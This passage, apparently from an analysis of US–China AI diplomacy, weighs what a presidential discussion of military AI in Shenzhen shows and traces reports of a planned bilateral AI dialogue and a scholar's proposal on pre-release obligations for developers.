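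Military AI does not appear in any of the four scientists' statements available in full, yet the two presidents discussed it in a Chinese city. Presidents can raise subjects that professors may not, so their discussion doesn't show that Chinese hosting leaves the subject open. The two leaders also had a strong interest in a friendly meeting. Three days earlier, Washington had taken steps to tighten its restrictions on advanced chips for Chinese users. An agreement without a text also required little of either leader.

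The promised AI dialogue is a meeting between delegations, separate from the Shenzhen summit. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the delegations would meet on 27 November and that preparations were under way within the trade talks, but it did not say where they would meet. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The picture caption beside his article still gave the date only as November. There seems to be no published report that the delegations met on the 27th, so the place and result of any session remain unknown.
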